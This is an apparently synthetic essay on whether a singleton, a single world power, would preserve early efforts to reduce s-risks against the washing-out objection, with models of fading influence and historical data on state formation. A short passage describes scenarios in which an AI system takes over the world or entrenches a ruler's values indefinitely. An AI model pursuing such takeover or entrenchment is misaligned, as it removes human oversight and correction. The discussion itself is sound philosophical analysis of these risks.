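# Would a Single World Power Preserve Early Efforts Against Future Suffering?

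## The washing-out objection and the singleton reply

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of events that cause suffering on a cosmically significant scale. Some researchers and charities work to reduce s-risks because they think the future may hold far more sentient beings than have lived so far, and that a wrong turn this century could make many of those lives miserable. A common objection is that the effects of this work will fade long before the far future. One reply appeals to a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. If advanced artificial intelligence (AI) leads to such an agency, and the agency keeps its values, early influences on those values could keep mattering for as long as the agency lasts.

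### Suffering risks and suffering-focused views

The usual definition of s-risks comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), where "significant" means significant relative to the expected future suffering that present actions can affect. For example, a civilisation that has spread to other stars might use trillions of digital minds for factory work and research. If those minds can suffer, which philosophers dispute, and nobody in power cares, an ordinary economy would produce misery on an enormous scale without anyone wanting it. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* classes such cases as incidental. S-risks can also be agential, where someone with great power causes suffering on purpose, or natural, where suffering like that of wild animals continues because no one steps in. The nearest historical parallel is factory farming.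 The number of land animals killed for meat each year rose from around 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020.

S-risks overlap only partly with existential risks, which cover extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals, to which some event adds 10²⁵ unhappy ones. Only about one in ten billion individuals would be unhappy, so the event barely reduces the future's potential. It is still an s-risk because the unhappy individuals would outnumber all the humans who have ever lived by about a hundred trillion to one.

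Suffering-focused moral views give reducing suffering, especially intense suffering, priority over creating happiness or other goods. Suppose someone could settle an empty planet with a billion happy people, but ten thousand others there would live in constant agony. A classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering at the same rate, would probably settle it, while someone with a strong suffering-focused view would leave it empty. DiGiovanni describes several versions. On some, a great deal of happiness can make up for a little suffering. On negative utilitarianism, as he describes it, no amount of happiness can make up for certain kinds of suffering. The Asymmetry is the narrower claim that creating a miserable life is bad, while creating a happy one is at best neutral.

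### How influence washes out

*Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks* (Baumann, 2020) identifies three beliefs behind the decision to work on these risks: that one should try to improve the long-term future, that suffering deserves priority, and that the worst outcomes account for most of the suffering one could prevent. The washing-out objection challenges the first belief, so it has force even against someone whose ethics are wholly suffering-focused.

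Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, state the objection precisely. If D(t) is the difference between two actions available today in their effect on the expected value of the world at a later time t, then the total difference between the actions is the sum of D(t) over the whole future. If D(t) shrinks fast enough as t grows, the early terms dominate the sum, and the length of the future adds almost nothing. The claim concerns expected differences, given what people can know when they act. Actual differences may well last forever, since a delayed train can change who meets whom and therefore who is born, but nobody can predict whether such effects will do good or harm.

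If a campaigner wins a law that protects digital minds from suffering, competition may undo it, because countries without the law can run their digital workers more cheaply and outgrow the countries that have it. The law's defenders may also die or lose office and be replaced by people who do not share their concern. Or engineers may invent a kind of mind that the law's definitions don't cover, or a weapon that shifts power to people who never accepted the law. The campaigner might hope to hold off these threats for a few decades, but holding them off for a million years looks much harder.

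Tomasik, a suffering-focused writer, presses the point hardest. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, he imagines a small mammal 50 million years ago that can do science. It notices that mammalian tails have been getting longer and concludes that they will keep getting longer indefinitely. People who expect a compassionate far future because moral concern has widened over the past few centuries may be making the same mistake. Tomasik thinks the burden of proof lies with anyone who believes that present human values will affect the distant future more than that animal's actions affected the present. The process he describes is usually called value drift, a change in the values of an agent or civilisation that its earlier values would not have approved.

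Baumann also worries that if the future is very large, vast numbers of autonomous people will help decide how it goes, which shrinks each person's share of influence. One can argue that this exactly cancels the astronomical stakes. But he also notes that the present generation can influence its successors, while they cannot influence it, so people alive now may have far more than an equal share. That advantage matters little if the successors overwrite what they inherit. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Christian Tarsney develop the doubts about distant influence in more detail.

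### Influencing which persistent state the world enters

Greaves and MacAskill accept that effects wash out in some decisions but deny that they do so in all. They treat every possible momentary condition of the world as a point in a space, and history as a path through that space. A persistent state is a region that the path, once inside, will in expectation not leave for an extremely long time. They then consider a case with two such regions, one much better than the other, where the world has entered neither but may soon enter one, and people can act today to change the odds.

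An action of that kind escapes the objection. If it moves a probability of δ from the worse region to the better one, the better region is better by v in each century, and the world stays in either for about T centuries, then the expected gain is roughly δ × v × T, which grows with T. The person acting has to foresee only a comparatively near event, the world's entry into one region or the other, rather than trace a chain of causes across a million years, because the region persists once the world has entered it. DiGiovanni adopts this answer for s-risks but warns that it may still be very hard to tell which persistent states are more prone to astronomical suffering.

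Extinction is the standard example because it is so clearly persistent. If humanity dies out, it is extremely unlikely to evolve again. Survival is less persistent, but humanity could still last for hundreds of thousands of years or far longer. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that if a hundred trillion lives are still to come, which is a cautious assumption, cutting the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives.

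The example is less clear-cut than it seems. According to Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived. Even if none did, aliens would perhaps have an even chance of eventually settling this part of the universe. Preventing human extinction would then affect who settles it much more than whether anyone does.

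People who work on s-risks face a more basic difficulty, because survival makes both very good and very bad futures possible. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares reducing extinction risk to buying more tickets in a lottery over possible futures, which becomes less attractive the more weight one gives to suffering. It advises suffering-focused people to cooperate with those who want humanity to survive, and to put their own effort into making bad futures less likely if it does. For that effort to have a lasting effect, there must be persistent states in which civilisation continues but which differ in how much suffering they contain.

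Greaves and MacAskill offer two candidates, both involving artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans in almost every domain. In one, an AI system takes over the world to pursue its own goals. In the other, an authoritarian leader uses AI to dominate the world, then hands control to a machine with the same goals as his. A ruling machine would not age, could copy itself, and could watch every part of society, so its power might last as long as civilisation does.

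Some people hold that nothing short of extinction has lasting effects, a view that Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) calls persistence skepticism. This view is awkward for many who find it attractive, because it gives them no long-term reason to prevent an AI takeover, since an AI that displaced humanity would probably build its own civilisation. Anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad in the long run already accepts that an event other than extinction can predictably change how good the far future is.

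### What a singleton is

Both AI scenarios end with one agency in charge of the world. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls this kind of world order a singleton, a term from set theory for a set with exactly one member. Among other powers, the agency at the top can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory.

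The definition leaves open who or what the agency is. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that no one else could threaten or thwart. Bostrom also allows for a singleton with no ruler, based on a self-enforcing moral code. Such a code might require followers to treat each other better than outsiders. Once enough people follow it and can check whether others do, outsiders gain by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. If it is detailed enough to coordinate action worldwide, the code and its followers together count as one agency. Advanced cultures that all arrived at the same values independently would also count.

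This makes the concept broader than that of a world government, which is one form a singleton can take. A singleton does not need ministries or a bureaucracy. A superintelligent machine might enforce a few background conditions, such as a ban on certain weapons, and remain almost undetectable in daily life while people pursued very different aims. A government of the whole Earth, on the other hand, would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. According to Bostrom, the various forms of singleton share an ability to solve global coordination problems such as arms races. He thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton.

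His discussion of what can go wrong shows the connection with washing out most clearly. When a single country adopts a ruinous system today, rivals may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, foreign technology may spread to it, and the example of happier societies may inspire reform. A bad singleton would face none of these corrections. But competition and outside influence would also erode the campaigner's law, so a world order that shuts them out removes some of the main causes of fading influence, whether the values in place are good or bad.

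### Singletons and lock-in

A singleton must be able to defend its supremacy, but by definition it can still change its mind about how to use it. Writers on the long-term future call the fixing of values lock-in. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define the term in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), where AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. A feature of the world locks in at a given time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes that have more than a trivial probability. In global value lock-in, the feature is the set of values that powerful actors hold.

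Forethought prefers this definition to simpler ones. Defining lock-in as a condition that no one can escape would leave out a central case, in which rulers could change course at any time but never choose to. Defining it as a condition that stays the same would leave out a society confined to an endless cycle of boom and bust. However, the terms "notable" and "much smaller" in the chosen definition are imprecise. The definition also makes lock-in an event, whereas a persistent state is a condition that may follow from such an event.

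A single world power could still change its values. A democratic world republic might revise its treatment of animals or digital minds after every election, for thousands of years. Forethought points out that even a world dictator might later give up power, or reflect at length and come to different values, though the essay describes a dictatorship as likely to entrench itself.

Values could also lock in without a singleton. If holding territory is much easier than taking it, a condition called defence-dominance, several powers might each keep what they have indefinitely. Forethought suggests that this could happen between star systems, in which case the first division of space among groups would largely settle whose values govern each region. Two rival countries might also build AI systems that enforce a permanent treaty. Parents or governments everywhere might one day choose the values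 of the beings they create, which would weaken one of the oldest sources of moral change even in a multipolar world, where there are several independent powers and none can control the rest.

### The reply in four steps

The singleton reply is a more specific version of the general answer about persistent states. It holds for someone who works on s-risks now only if four things are true.

1. A singleton forms.
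2. The singleton keeps its values.
3. Influence from before the singleton formed reaches those values.
4. That influence reduces suffering.

Each step can fail even if the earlier ones hold. The first fails if power stays divided, on Earth or in space. The second fails if the singleton's values drift even though it is secure. Tomasik gives the example of a world government whose aims emerge from the society it governs and shift as that society changes.

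Even a perfectly stable singleton does not guarantee the third step, because it protects only the values it has when the drift stops. Tomasik thinks values may drift so much before then that the ones that become permanent will look almost completely alien to people living today. In that case, the campaigner's work would have washed out before anything existed that could preserve it.

A possible counterweight is Forethought's account of how entrenchment can build on itself. A government that secures its power for ten years may use that time to secure another twenty, and then forty more, so the decisive moment can come well before the technology for permanent control exists. The essay's example is the United States constitution. If the United States leads in developing superintelligence and builds liberal principles into AI-enforced institutions, its eighteenth-century founders will have shaped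 the far future. Whether present efforts last therefore depends heavily on how long values take to settle and how much changes before then.

The fourth step can fail even when a present-day movement gets exactly the values it wanted into the singleton. For example, the movement might teach people to treasure wild nature, and a singleton with this value might then spread wildlife to other planets. DiGiovanni lists this outcome among possible s-risks, because most people who love nature give little thought to the suffering of the animals in it. The movement's influence would then last but add to suffering, which would be worse than if it had faded.

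The reply needs all four steps to hold, so it is less likely than any one of them. Someone who gave each step a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, should give all four together about 24 per cent. This figure is only an illustration, and the last two steps can hold in part. An early effort might shape a singleton's values slightly, or prevent only some kinds of suffering. Even if a step fails, present work could still matter, because lock-in without a singleton could also preserve early influence.

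## How fast influence fades, and what a singleton would change

The long-run value of winning a law that protects digital minds depends on how often something happens that makes the win irrelevant. If that happens about once a century, almost none of the value will be left in a thousand years, while at about once in a million years, almost all of it will remain. The philosopher Christian Tarsney has built a model that uses this rate to compare work on the far future with work on the present.

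### A model of fading

Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* compares two ways to spend a million dollars. A grant to public health in poor countries buys about 10,000 years of healthy life. A grant to reduce existential risk, for example through pandemic research, slightly raises the probability that an intelligent civilisation exists a thousand years from now. Tarsney sets the start of the far future at that date, assuming that nobody can predict particular events beyond it.

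After that, some event may nullify the difference the second grant made. A catastrophe may destroy the civilisation that the grant saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved by then and taken its place, so that the grant no longer matters. For the campaigner's law, the equivalents are a repeal and a later movement that would have passed the same law anyway. Tarsney assumes that such events arrive at a constant rate of r per year. The probability that none has happened by year t is then e^(−rt), and in slightly simplified notation the expected value of the long-term grant is

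EV = p × ∫ [v_E + v_S × n(t)] × e^(−rt) dt

where the integral runs from the start of the far future until the universe can no longer support life. The grant raises the probability of the better state by p. That state is better by v_E per year on Earth and by v_S per year around each settled star, and n(t) is the number of stars that people have settled by year t.

Tarsney mostly picks numbers that count against the long-term grant. He supposes that if all of humanity spent a thousand years working only on its survival, it could raise its chance of surviving by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He leaves r open because it is the hardest number to estimate and affects the result most.

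If civilisation spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, the long-term grant wins when r is below about 0.000135 per year, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years. If humanity never leaves the solar system, r has to be below about 0.000000012 per year, or one event every 83 million years. Tarsney finds it plausible but not obvious that r is below the space-settlement threshold, and considers the Earth-bound threshold extremely demanding. Less cautious inputs would make both easier to meet. If p were one in ten billion and the solar system held a hundred times as much value as today, the Earth-bound threshold would rise to 0.006 per year.

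Growth explains the gap between the two thresholds. A civilisation that spreads in every direction settles a volume that grows with the cube of time. While it is still filling the Milky Way, a tenfold fall in r makes the grant worth about ten thousand times as much, since its influence lasts ten times as long and reaches a thousand times as many stars. But at a fading rate of 1 per cent a year, nearly all of the influence disappears before settlers have reached many stars, so space settlement raises the grant's value by only a few per cent.

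Faster growth could in principle offset fading. Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, calculates that if civilisation has a 10 per cent chance of ending each century, population growth of 11 per cent a century keeps the expected number of people constant. By the same arithmetic, a loss of 1 per cent a year would require the population to grow about 2.7-fold every century, for ever. Sittler notes that known physics rules this out. In the long run a civilisation can grow at most cubically, and exponential decay eventually overtakes cubic growth.

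### Do changes in values fade faster?

Tarsney's thresholds are for a grant that helps civilisation survive. Work on s-risks more often aims to change what a surviving civilisation cares about, and Tarsney suspects that r is higher for such work, because later generations can undo a change in values or make the same change themselves. MichaelA, in the forum post *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism (Tarsney, 2020)* (2021), accepted the point and put somewhat less weight on preventing the lock-in of bad values. A commenter, jackmalde, objected that Tarsney hardly argues for the point and that lock-in implies persistence, citing Greaves and MacAskill on strong world governments. MichaelA replied that the doubt was about whether an apparent lock-in would turn out to be a real one.

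A singleton could make r very small for values as well, but only if it would keep any concern for suffering it started with, and would stay indifferent if it started out indifferent. Tarsney calls the second condition complement persistence. Suppose an indifferent singleton would come to care about suffering on its own after 500 years of reflection. An early effort that made it care from the start would then make a difference for only 500 years, however long the singleton lasted. That effort might still prevent a great deal of suffering, but it would not influence the far future.

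### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the parts fit together. Suppose a movement has just changed how people treat digital minds. If its influence fades by 1 per cent a year in a competitive world, about 0.005 per cent of its current influence will remain after 1,000 years.

Now suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a singleton forms, and a 10 per cent chance that the movement's influence reaches its values if it does. Inside the singleton, influence fades at a rate of one in a million a year. If the singleton forms straight away, the expected share that remains after t years is

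0.8 × e^(−0.01t) + 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−0.000001t)

After one century, the competitive world contributes 29 per cent and the singleton 2 per cent. The singleton overtakes it after about 370 years. After 1,000 years, the competitive world contributes 0.004 per cent and the singleton 2 per cent. After a million years, the singleton contributes 0.7 per cent, while the competitive world's contribution has more than four thousand zeros after the decimal point. Over all time, the competitive world provides the equivalent of 80 years of full influence, and the singleton 20,000 years.

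| Change to the example | Left after 1,000 years | Singleton's part of that | Left after a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Chance of a singleton 2%, not 20% | 0.2% | 98% | 0.07% |
| Chance of reaching its values 1%, not 10% | 0.2% | 98% | 0.07% |
| Fading in a competitive world 0.1% a year, not 1% | 31% | 6% | 0.7% |
| Fading inside the singleton one in 100,000 a year, not one in a million | 2.0% | 99.8% | 0.00009% |

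If the estimate of either probability is ten times too high, the singleton's contribution will be only ten times too high. Errors in the fading rates matter more because the rates are in the exponent. If influence fades more slowly outside a singleton, the competitive world accounts for most of what remains after 1,000 years, but by 10,000 years its contribution has fallen to 0.004 per cent and the singleton again accounts for most of the remainder. The fading rate inside the singleton hardly affects the result at 1,000 years, but over a million years it matters more than anything else in the example.

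The singleton dominates partly because the example contains no other way for influence to last. Tarsney points out in a footnote that if the true value of r is unknown, the lowest rate that anyone takes seriously determines how much influence to expect in the distant future, because by then influence has vanished in all the other cases. Suppose that in a world without a singleton there were a 2 per cent chance that influence also fades at only one in a million a year, perhaps because several powers hold their territory securely. That possibility would contribute 1.6 per cent after 1,000 years, nearly as much as the singleton does. The example therefore supports the claim that lasting influence depends on very stable conditions, but it supports the importance of a singleton only to the extent that a singleton is the most likely source of those conditions.

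### Influence lost before the singleton forms

The example also assumes that the singleton forms at once. In reality the movement would have to wait, and its influence would fade at the competitive rate until the singleton formed. Sittler's model of extinction risk has a suitable structure, with a high risk in each century until some event happens and a low risk from then on. If the risk is 10 per cent a century for the next thousand years and then drops to 0.1 per cent, civilisation's expected lifespan is about 35,000 years, but it has only about a one-in-three chance of reaching the safe period.

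The formation of a singleton would lower the rate at which influence on values fades. If the movement's influence fades at 1 per cent a year until then, 74 per cent survives a wait of 30 years, 37 per cent survives a century, and less than 1 per cent survives 500 years. The 10 per cent chance of reaching the singleton's values has to account for both this loss and the difficulty of getting the remaining influence into those values. If surviving influence has a 30 per cent chance of getting in, the 10 per cent figure fits a wait of about 110 years. With a wait of 400 years, the overall chance falls to about 0.5 per cent, and the singleton's contribution after 1,000 years drops from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Beyond about 230 years, the 10 per cent figure is impossible at this rate of fading, because less than a tenth of the influence would be left to pass on.

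Assuming a constant 1 per cent may also overstate how much of the movement's influence survives. If a singleton arises from a rapid change in technology, old laws and loyalties could count for least in the years just before it forms. On the other hand, people who are close to the builders when the values are set might have far more influence than usual. The calculation measures only how much influence survives, so it would give the same result for a movement whose success made suffering worse.

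### Schwitzgebel's washout arguments

Tarsney's model allows for influence that lasts millions of years. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, tries to rule out influence over a billion years or more. He opposes longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should largely determine what we do, and gives three separate arguments against counting effects that distant at all.

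His negligibility argument relies on compounding. Suppose a donation has a 50 per cent chance of losing its good effects each century, close to the 1 per cent a year in the worked example. The chance that the effects last a billion years is then one in 2 to the power of ten million. *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022) quotes an earlier version, in which a 1 per cent existential risk per century makes it practically impossible for humanity to last a million years.

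A singleton is the natural reply to the claim that influence fades. Schwitzgebel considers a similar arrangement, a rigid world government that uses AI to fix today's values for a billion years. He thinks it unlikely, because it might be too inflexible to survive surprises and creative future generations would probably escape its control. For the sake of argument, he still grants a 1 per cent chance that good values become locked in and existential risk almost disappears, followed by a 1 per cent chance of washout every million years. Once locked in, the values would have only a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting a billion years.

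This calculation is more favourable to the singleton reply than it first appears. On the same figures, the chance that good values become locked in and last another 100 million years is about 0.4 per cent, which is small but not negligible. Schwitzgebel's argument is aimed at the billion-year future, and there it is strong, since even the singleton in the worked example, which loses influence at a rate of only one in a million a year, would have practically none left after a billion years. But for people who work on s-risks, a few million years of astronomical suffering would be reason enough to act, and Schwitzgebel leaves open whether the point beyond which we should ignore effects lies at ten thousand years or ten million.

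Compounding also assumes that the risk in each period is independent of what came before. Sittler describes two possibilities. In the first, a few causes account for most of the danger, so a civilisation that has survived a thousand centuries has probably dealt with them and faces low risk from then on. In the second, danger comes from an endless supply of new technologies, each with a small chance of causing disaster, so past survival offers little reassurance. A singleton that could control which technologies people develop might bring the world closer to the first case. It would still face threats from within, and new ones might keep appearing.

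The cluelessness argument is harder to answer by appealing to a singleton. Schwitzgebel thinks we cannot tell which present actions would be good for the world in a billion years, and shows how easy it is to make up a case for absurd ones. Suppose a nuclear war now had a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity, but frightened the survivors into cutting existential risk from 2 to 1.9 per cent a century. Humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years would rise from 13.3 to 14.0 per cent. In another story, humanity will destroy itself and ruin the planet within 10,000 years anyway, so it should die out peacefully now and leave the Earth to the dolphins. He doesn't believe either conclusion, but he thinks longtermists' own stories about the next billion years are no better supported.

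Like any persistent state, a singleton would shorten the chain of events that a campaigner has to predict. But the campaigner would still have to judge what its founding values would lead to over millions of years, in conditions that nobody has seen. *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"* (Webb 2021) models this kind of difficulty. In the model, an altruist receives signals about how much good a project will do, and the signals are noisier for effects further in the future. If the noise grows fast enough, the project's expected value can be finite, and lower than that of a short-term project, even if its effects appear to last forever.

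Thorstad's *The scope of longtermism* separates these problems more finely, and Harris's *Summary* of the paper gives their names. Rapid diminution means that effects do not persist. Washing out, which Thorstad uses in a narrower sense than usual, means that effects persist but people cannot predict them. Option unawareness means that people do not know what their best options are. A singleton would remove much of the rapid diminution after its formation and some of the unpredictability, but it would not reveal options that people have not thought of.

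### The argument from infinite consequences

Schwitzgebel's remaining argument assumes that an action's effects never stop spreading. A raised hand disturbs nearby particles, which disturb others, and so on without end. If the universe lasts for ever, rare random fluctuations will eventually produce new galaxies, and what happens in them will depend in part on that raised hand. Every action would then have infinitely many good effects and infinitely many bad ones. If giving a million dollars to charity does m units of good in the near term, its total value is m + ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. The total value of spending the money on burning down a neighbour's house is also undefined. Even someone who gives this cosmology only a 0.1 per cent chance of being true ends up with undefined expected values for every action.

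A singleton would not solve this problem, because the stray effects would continue outside its reach and long after its end. *Longtermism in an Infinite World* (Tarsney and Wilkinson, 2023) offers a better answer. It compares two options place by place and counts only the places where the choice changes the probability of something good or bad happening. Suppose the inhabitants of a distant galaxy will be happy if a coin lands heads under one option, and if it lands tails under the other. The choice may change what happens there, but the odds are the same either way, so the galaxy is not counted. Random events after the last stars die are like the coin toss, because nobody has any evidence that charity would make them better or worse than arson would.

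The remaining hard cases resemble the one in the singleton reply. A future civilisation might learn to create new universes, or to run infinitely many computations that contain minds. Changing that civilisation's values today would then change the odds for infinitely many places, and Tarsney and Wilkinson give efforts to influence future values and institutions as an example. In some such cases their approach still ranks the options, and the far future matters even more than before. In others it gives no ranking, and perhaps neither option is better. Wilkinson's *The unexpected value of the future* argues that a similar breakdown may occur even without infinite consequences. Extreme outcomes may be probable enough, relative to their size, that the possible values of humanity's future have no well-defined average, and a singleton would not fix that either.

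### Small probabilities of vast stakes

Many people distrust any argument in which a minute chance of an enormous benefit outweighs a reliable good. In Pascal's mugging, the standard example, an unarmed stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. If the promised reward is large enough, handing over the wallet seems to have the higher expected value, even if the chance of receiving the reward is tiny. Schwitzgebel suggests that longtermism may have the same structure. He proposes lowering confidence faster than the promised benefit grows, so that larger promises add less and less to the expected value.

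Tarsney takes the worry seriously because his own results raise it. If he gives space settlement a one-in-a-thousand chance, and gives the same chance to a fading rate of at most one in a million a year, the long-term grant does at least 47 times as much expected good as the health grant. But this advantage depends on both assumptions being true, which has a one-in-a-million chance, and on the money making any difference, which has a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance. He thinks most of the expected value could depend on circumstances with a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less.

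In the worked example, a movement's influence has a 2 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, which is too high to be Pascalian. The chance of it lasting a million years is 0.7 per cent, so a thousandfold increase in duration reduces the chance by less than two thirds. Schwitzgebel's advice to let confidence fall sharply as the stakes rise would be wrong for the singleton in this example, because if it formed with stable values, the influence would be likely to last through all the later centuries. Someone who rejects the 2 per cent should therefore say which input they dispute, and the fading rate inside the singleton is an obvious candidate.

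The probabilities are tiny again when we consider one person's contribution. A donor might have a one-in-a-billion chance of deciding whether the movement succeeds, and a singleton cannot change that. However, the chance is so small largely because a large effort is being divided into small pieces. Tarsney gets his 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ this way, from a one-point gain that all of humanity would achieve together. A single vote among ten million has about a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election, and few people consider voting a form of Pascal's mugging. The comparison holds only if the movement as a whole has a reasonable chance of success. If even a thousand times as many donors would probably achieve nothing, the objection still applies.

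Tarsney also has a reply for people who don't want to maximise expected value when probabilities are tiny. Everyone is already very uncertain about how much good and bad the universe contains apart from their own choices. Given this uncertainty, an option with a small chance of a huge benefit can be at least as likely as its rival to reach any given level of total value, and more likely to reach some levels. People can then prefer that option even if they have no special liking for long shots. Tarsney thinks this argument probably favours work on existential risk where that work has the higher expected value, but he considers the case borderline, and other reasonable estimates of the probabilities could reverse the conclusion.

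## What history suggests about world unification and lasting values

The figures in the worked example, a 20 per cent chance that a singleton forms and a one-in-a-million yearly rate at which influence inside it fades, were assumptions not based on evidence. The closest historical evidence is the growth of states over the past 5,000 years for the chance of formation, and how long empires, constitutions and religions have lasted for the rate of fading.

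### The trend towards larger political units

Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, a claim he calls the "singleton hypothesis". He notes that people once lived in bands of hunter-gatherers and have since formed chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and, most recently, regional alliances and international bodies. He argues that continuing this trend would lead to a single level of organization above all the others. Support for a singleton could also grow, he adds, if problems such as arms races get worse and nothing else can solve them, though people may resist if they think its drawbacks would outweigh its benefits.

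The anthropologist Carneiro, in *From Autonomous Villages to the State* (2005), estimates that around 1500 BC there were about half a million independent political units, most of them single villages. By 2005 there were 193. He attributes the decline to war on enclosed land. In the Amazon forest, villagers who lost a war could move away and plant new fields. In the coastal valleys of Peru, enclosed by desert, mountains and sea, the losers had nowhere to go and had to submit. Victorious villages there grew into chiefdoms, and chiefdoms into kingdoms. Carneiro finds the same pattern along the Nile, the Indus, and the Tigris and Euphrates.

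He calls the trend towards a world state irresistible, but thinks it would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years to complete. He also holds that societies never give up their sovereignty voluntarily. If his theory is right, the whole Earth now resembles a Peruvian valley, because the losers of a war have no good land left to flee to. Settling space would give them somewhere to go again, so a singleton would be more likely to form before people spread to other stars than after.

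### Projected dates for a world state

A plain count of countries treats Monaco and China alike. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, therefore uses an "effective number" that gives large units more weight:

N = A² / (A₁² + A₂² + A₃² + …)

A is the world's total land area outside Antarctica, and A₁, A₂ and so on are the areas of the polities, meaning independent political units of any kind. Four polities with 45, 29, 21 and 5 per cent of the land have an effective number of 3.0. Taagepera measured areas from historical atlases and found that the effective number fell from perhaps a million before the first states to 24 in 1995. When he used population instead of area, it fell from about a thousand to 15.

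The best-fitting curve for area is N = 1300 × e^(−0.0019t), where N is the effective number and t is the year AD. N halves about every 365 years and reaches one around the year 3800. The population curve falls more slowly, fits less well and reaches one around 4300. Because a world state must contain all the land and all the people, Taagepera also requires the two curves to reach one together, which gives a date around 4000. He interprets such dates as the point at which a world state becomes as likely as not, and considers one before about 2600 very unlikely if this trend continues.

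Other researchers have extended different trends. Taagepera reports projections that Naroll, Marano and Carneiro made in the 1960s and 1970s. In *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data* (2004), Peregrine, Ember and Ember fitted a curve to the political integration of 289 archaeological traditions over 12,000 years. In *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (2024), Taagepera and Nemčok updated the effective numbers and combined them with the sizes of the largest states.

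| Projection | Trend | Date of a world state |
|---|---|---|
| Naroll, 1967 | Past empires | Even chance by 2200 |
| Marano, 1973 | Area of the largest empire | 3500 |
| Carneiro, 1978 | Number of political units | 2300 |
| Taagepera, 1997 | Effective number by area | 3800 |
| | Effective number by population | 4300 |
| Peregrine and colleagues, 2004 | Political integration | Likely by 5000 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Effective number by area | 3700 |
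| | Effective number by population | 5000 |
| | Both, with sizes of the largest states | 4600 |

The dates span 2,800 years, and the early ones now look doubtful. Naroll assumed that the world would always contain at least one state as large as the Soviet Union, which broke up 24 years later. A single curve also overstates the population trend. The effective number by population was about 5 in AD 100, when Han China and Rome were near their height, about 5 again after 1800, and 15 in 1995. On this measure, the world's people are no more politically concentrated than they were nineteen centuries ago, and the downward slope comes from the preceding three thousand years. Land did become more concentrated, but partly because empires absorbed steppe, desert and tundra where hardly anyone lived. States have now claimed nearly all such land, so an empire larger than any before it would have to take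 territory from other states or merge with them.

Even if the later dates are right, they do little to support the singleton reply. If a movement's influence fades at the competitive world's rate of 1 per cent a year, about two billionths of it would remain after two thousand years. About 6 per cent would remain by 2300, Carneiro's date. The historical trend is therefore much better evidence that a singleton will form someday than that one will form in time to preserve anything people do now.

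### Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Wendt argues from a mechanism instead of a curve. People and groups want others to recognise them as equals, and fight when others refuse. War remains possible as long as no authority stands above states, and it does more damage as weapons tend to become more destructive. States respond by accepting common rules, then a world society, then a system of collective security. Each arrangement is unstable as long as some people lack secure recognition. The process ends when one global authority holds a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. Wendt guesses that this will take one or two centuries, though his argument does not depend on the date.

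Shannon and Wendt (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, debated whether an inevitable world state leaves enough room for human choice. Shannon objected that inevitability fits badly with the idea that made Wendt's name, that relations among states are what states make of them. Wendt's view is that choices affect how a world state comes about, but not whether it does. In a talk at Hiram College, Wendt (2015) still called a world state inevitable.

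The step from destructive weapons to a common government seems the weakest. Nuclear weapons have made war between great powers extremely dangerous since 1945, but those powers have so far responded with deterrence and arms control treaties and kept their sovereignty. A sufficiently destructive war could also stop unification before it is complete. Wendt's world state could exist without a central army or decision-making body, so it might have no single set of values to preserve.

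### Failed empires, weak leagues and hostile coalitions

No empire has come close to ruling the world. By Taagepera's measurements, the British Empire was the largest, with about 27 per cent of the world's land in 1920. Most of its territory became independent within half a century. Spain's empire shrank from 13.7 million square kilometres in 1810 to 0.9 million in 1830.

Attempts to unite the world by agreement have produced much weaker bodies. Bostrom suggests that a catastrophe could speed up the formation of a singleton, and points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. But even after tens of millions of deaths, governments handed over little power. The League had no army and depended on the great powers to enforce its decisions, which they were reluctant to do. The permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its actions. Chase-Dunn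 and Inoue (2010), in *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy*, call the UN a "proto-state", partly because its members, unlike the provinces of a federal state, can legitimately go to war with each other and remain members.

After 1945, many people wanted a world federation. By 1950 the movement for one claimed 156,000 members in 22 countries, and six US states had asked for a constitutional amendment that would let the country join. The movement faded as the Cold War began. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had warned that world government would be a way to dominate the world, while an American official could not imagine the Soviet Union joining any union that was not run from Moscow. Each side feared a singleton controlled by the other, which gave both a strong reason to oppose having one at all.

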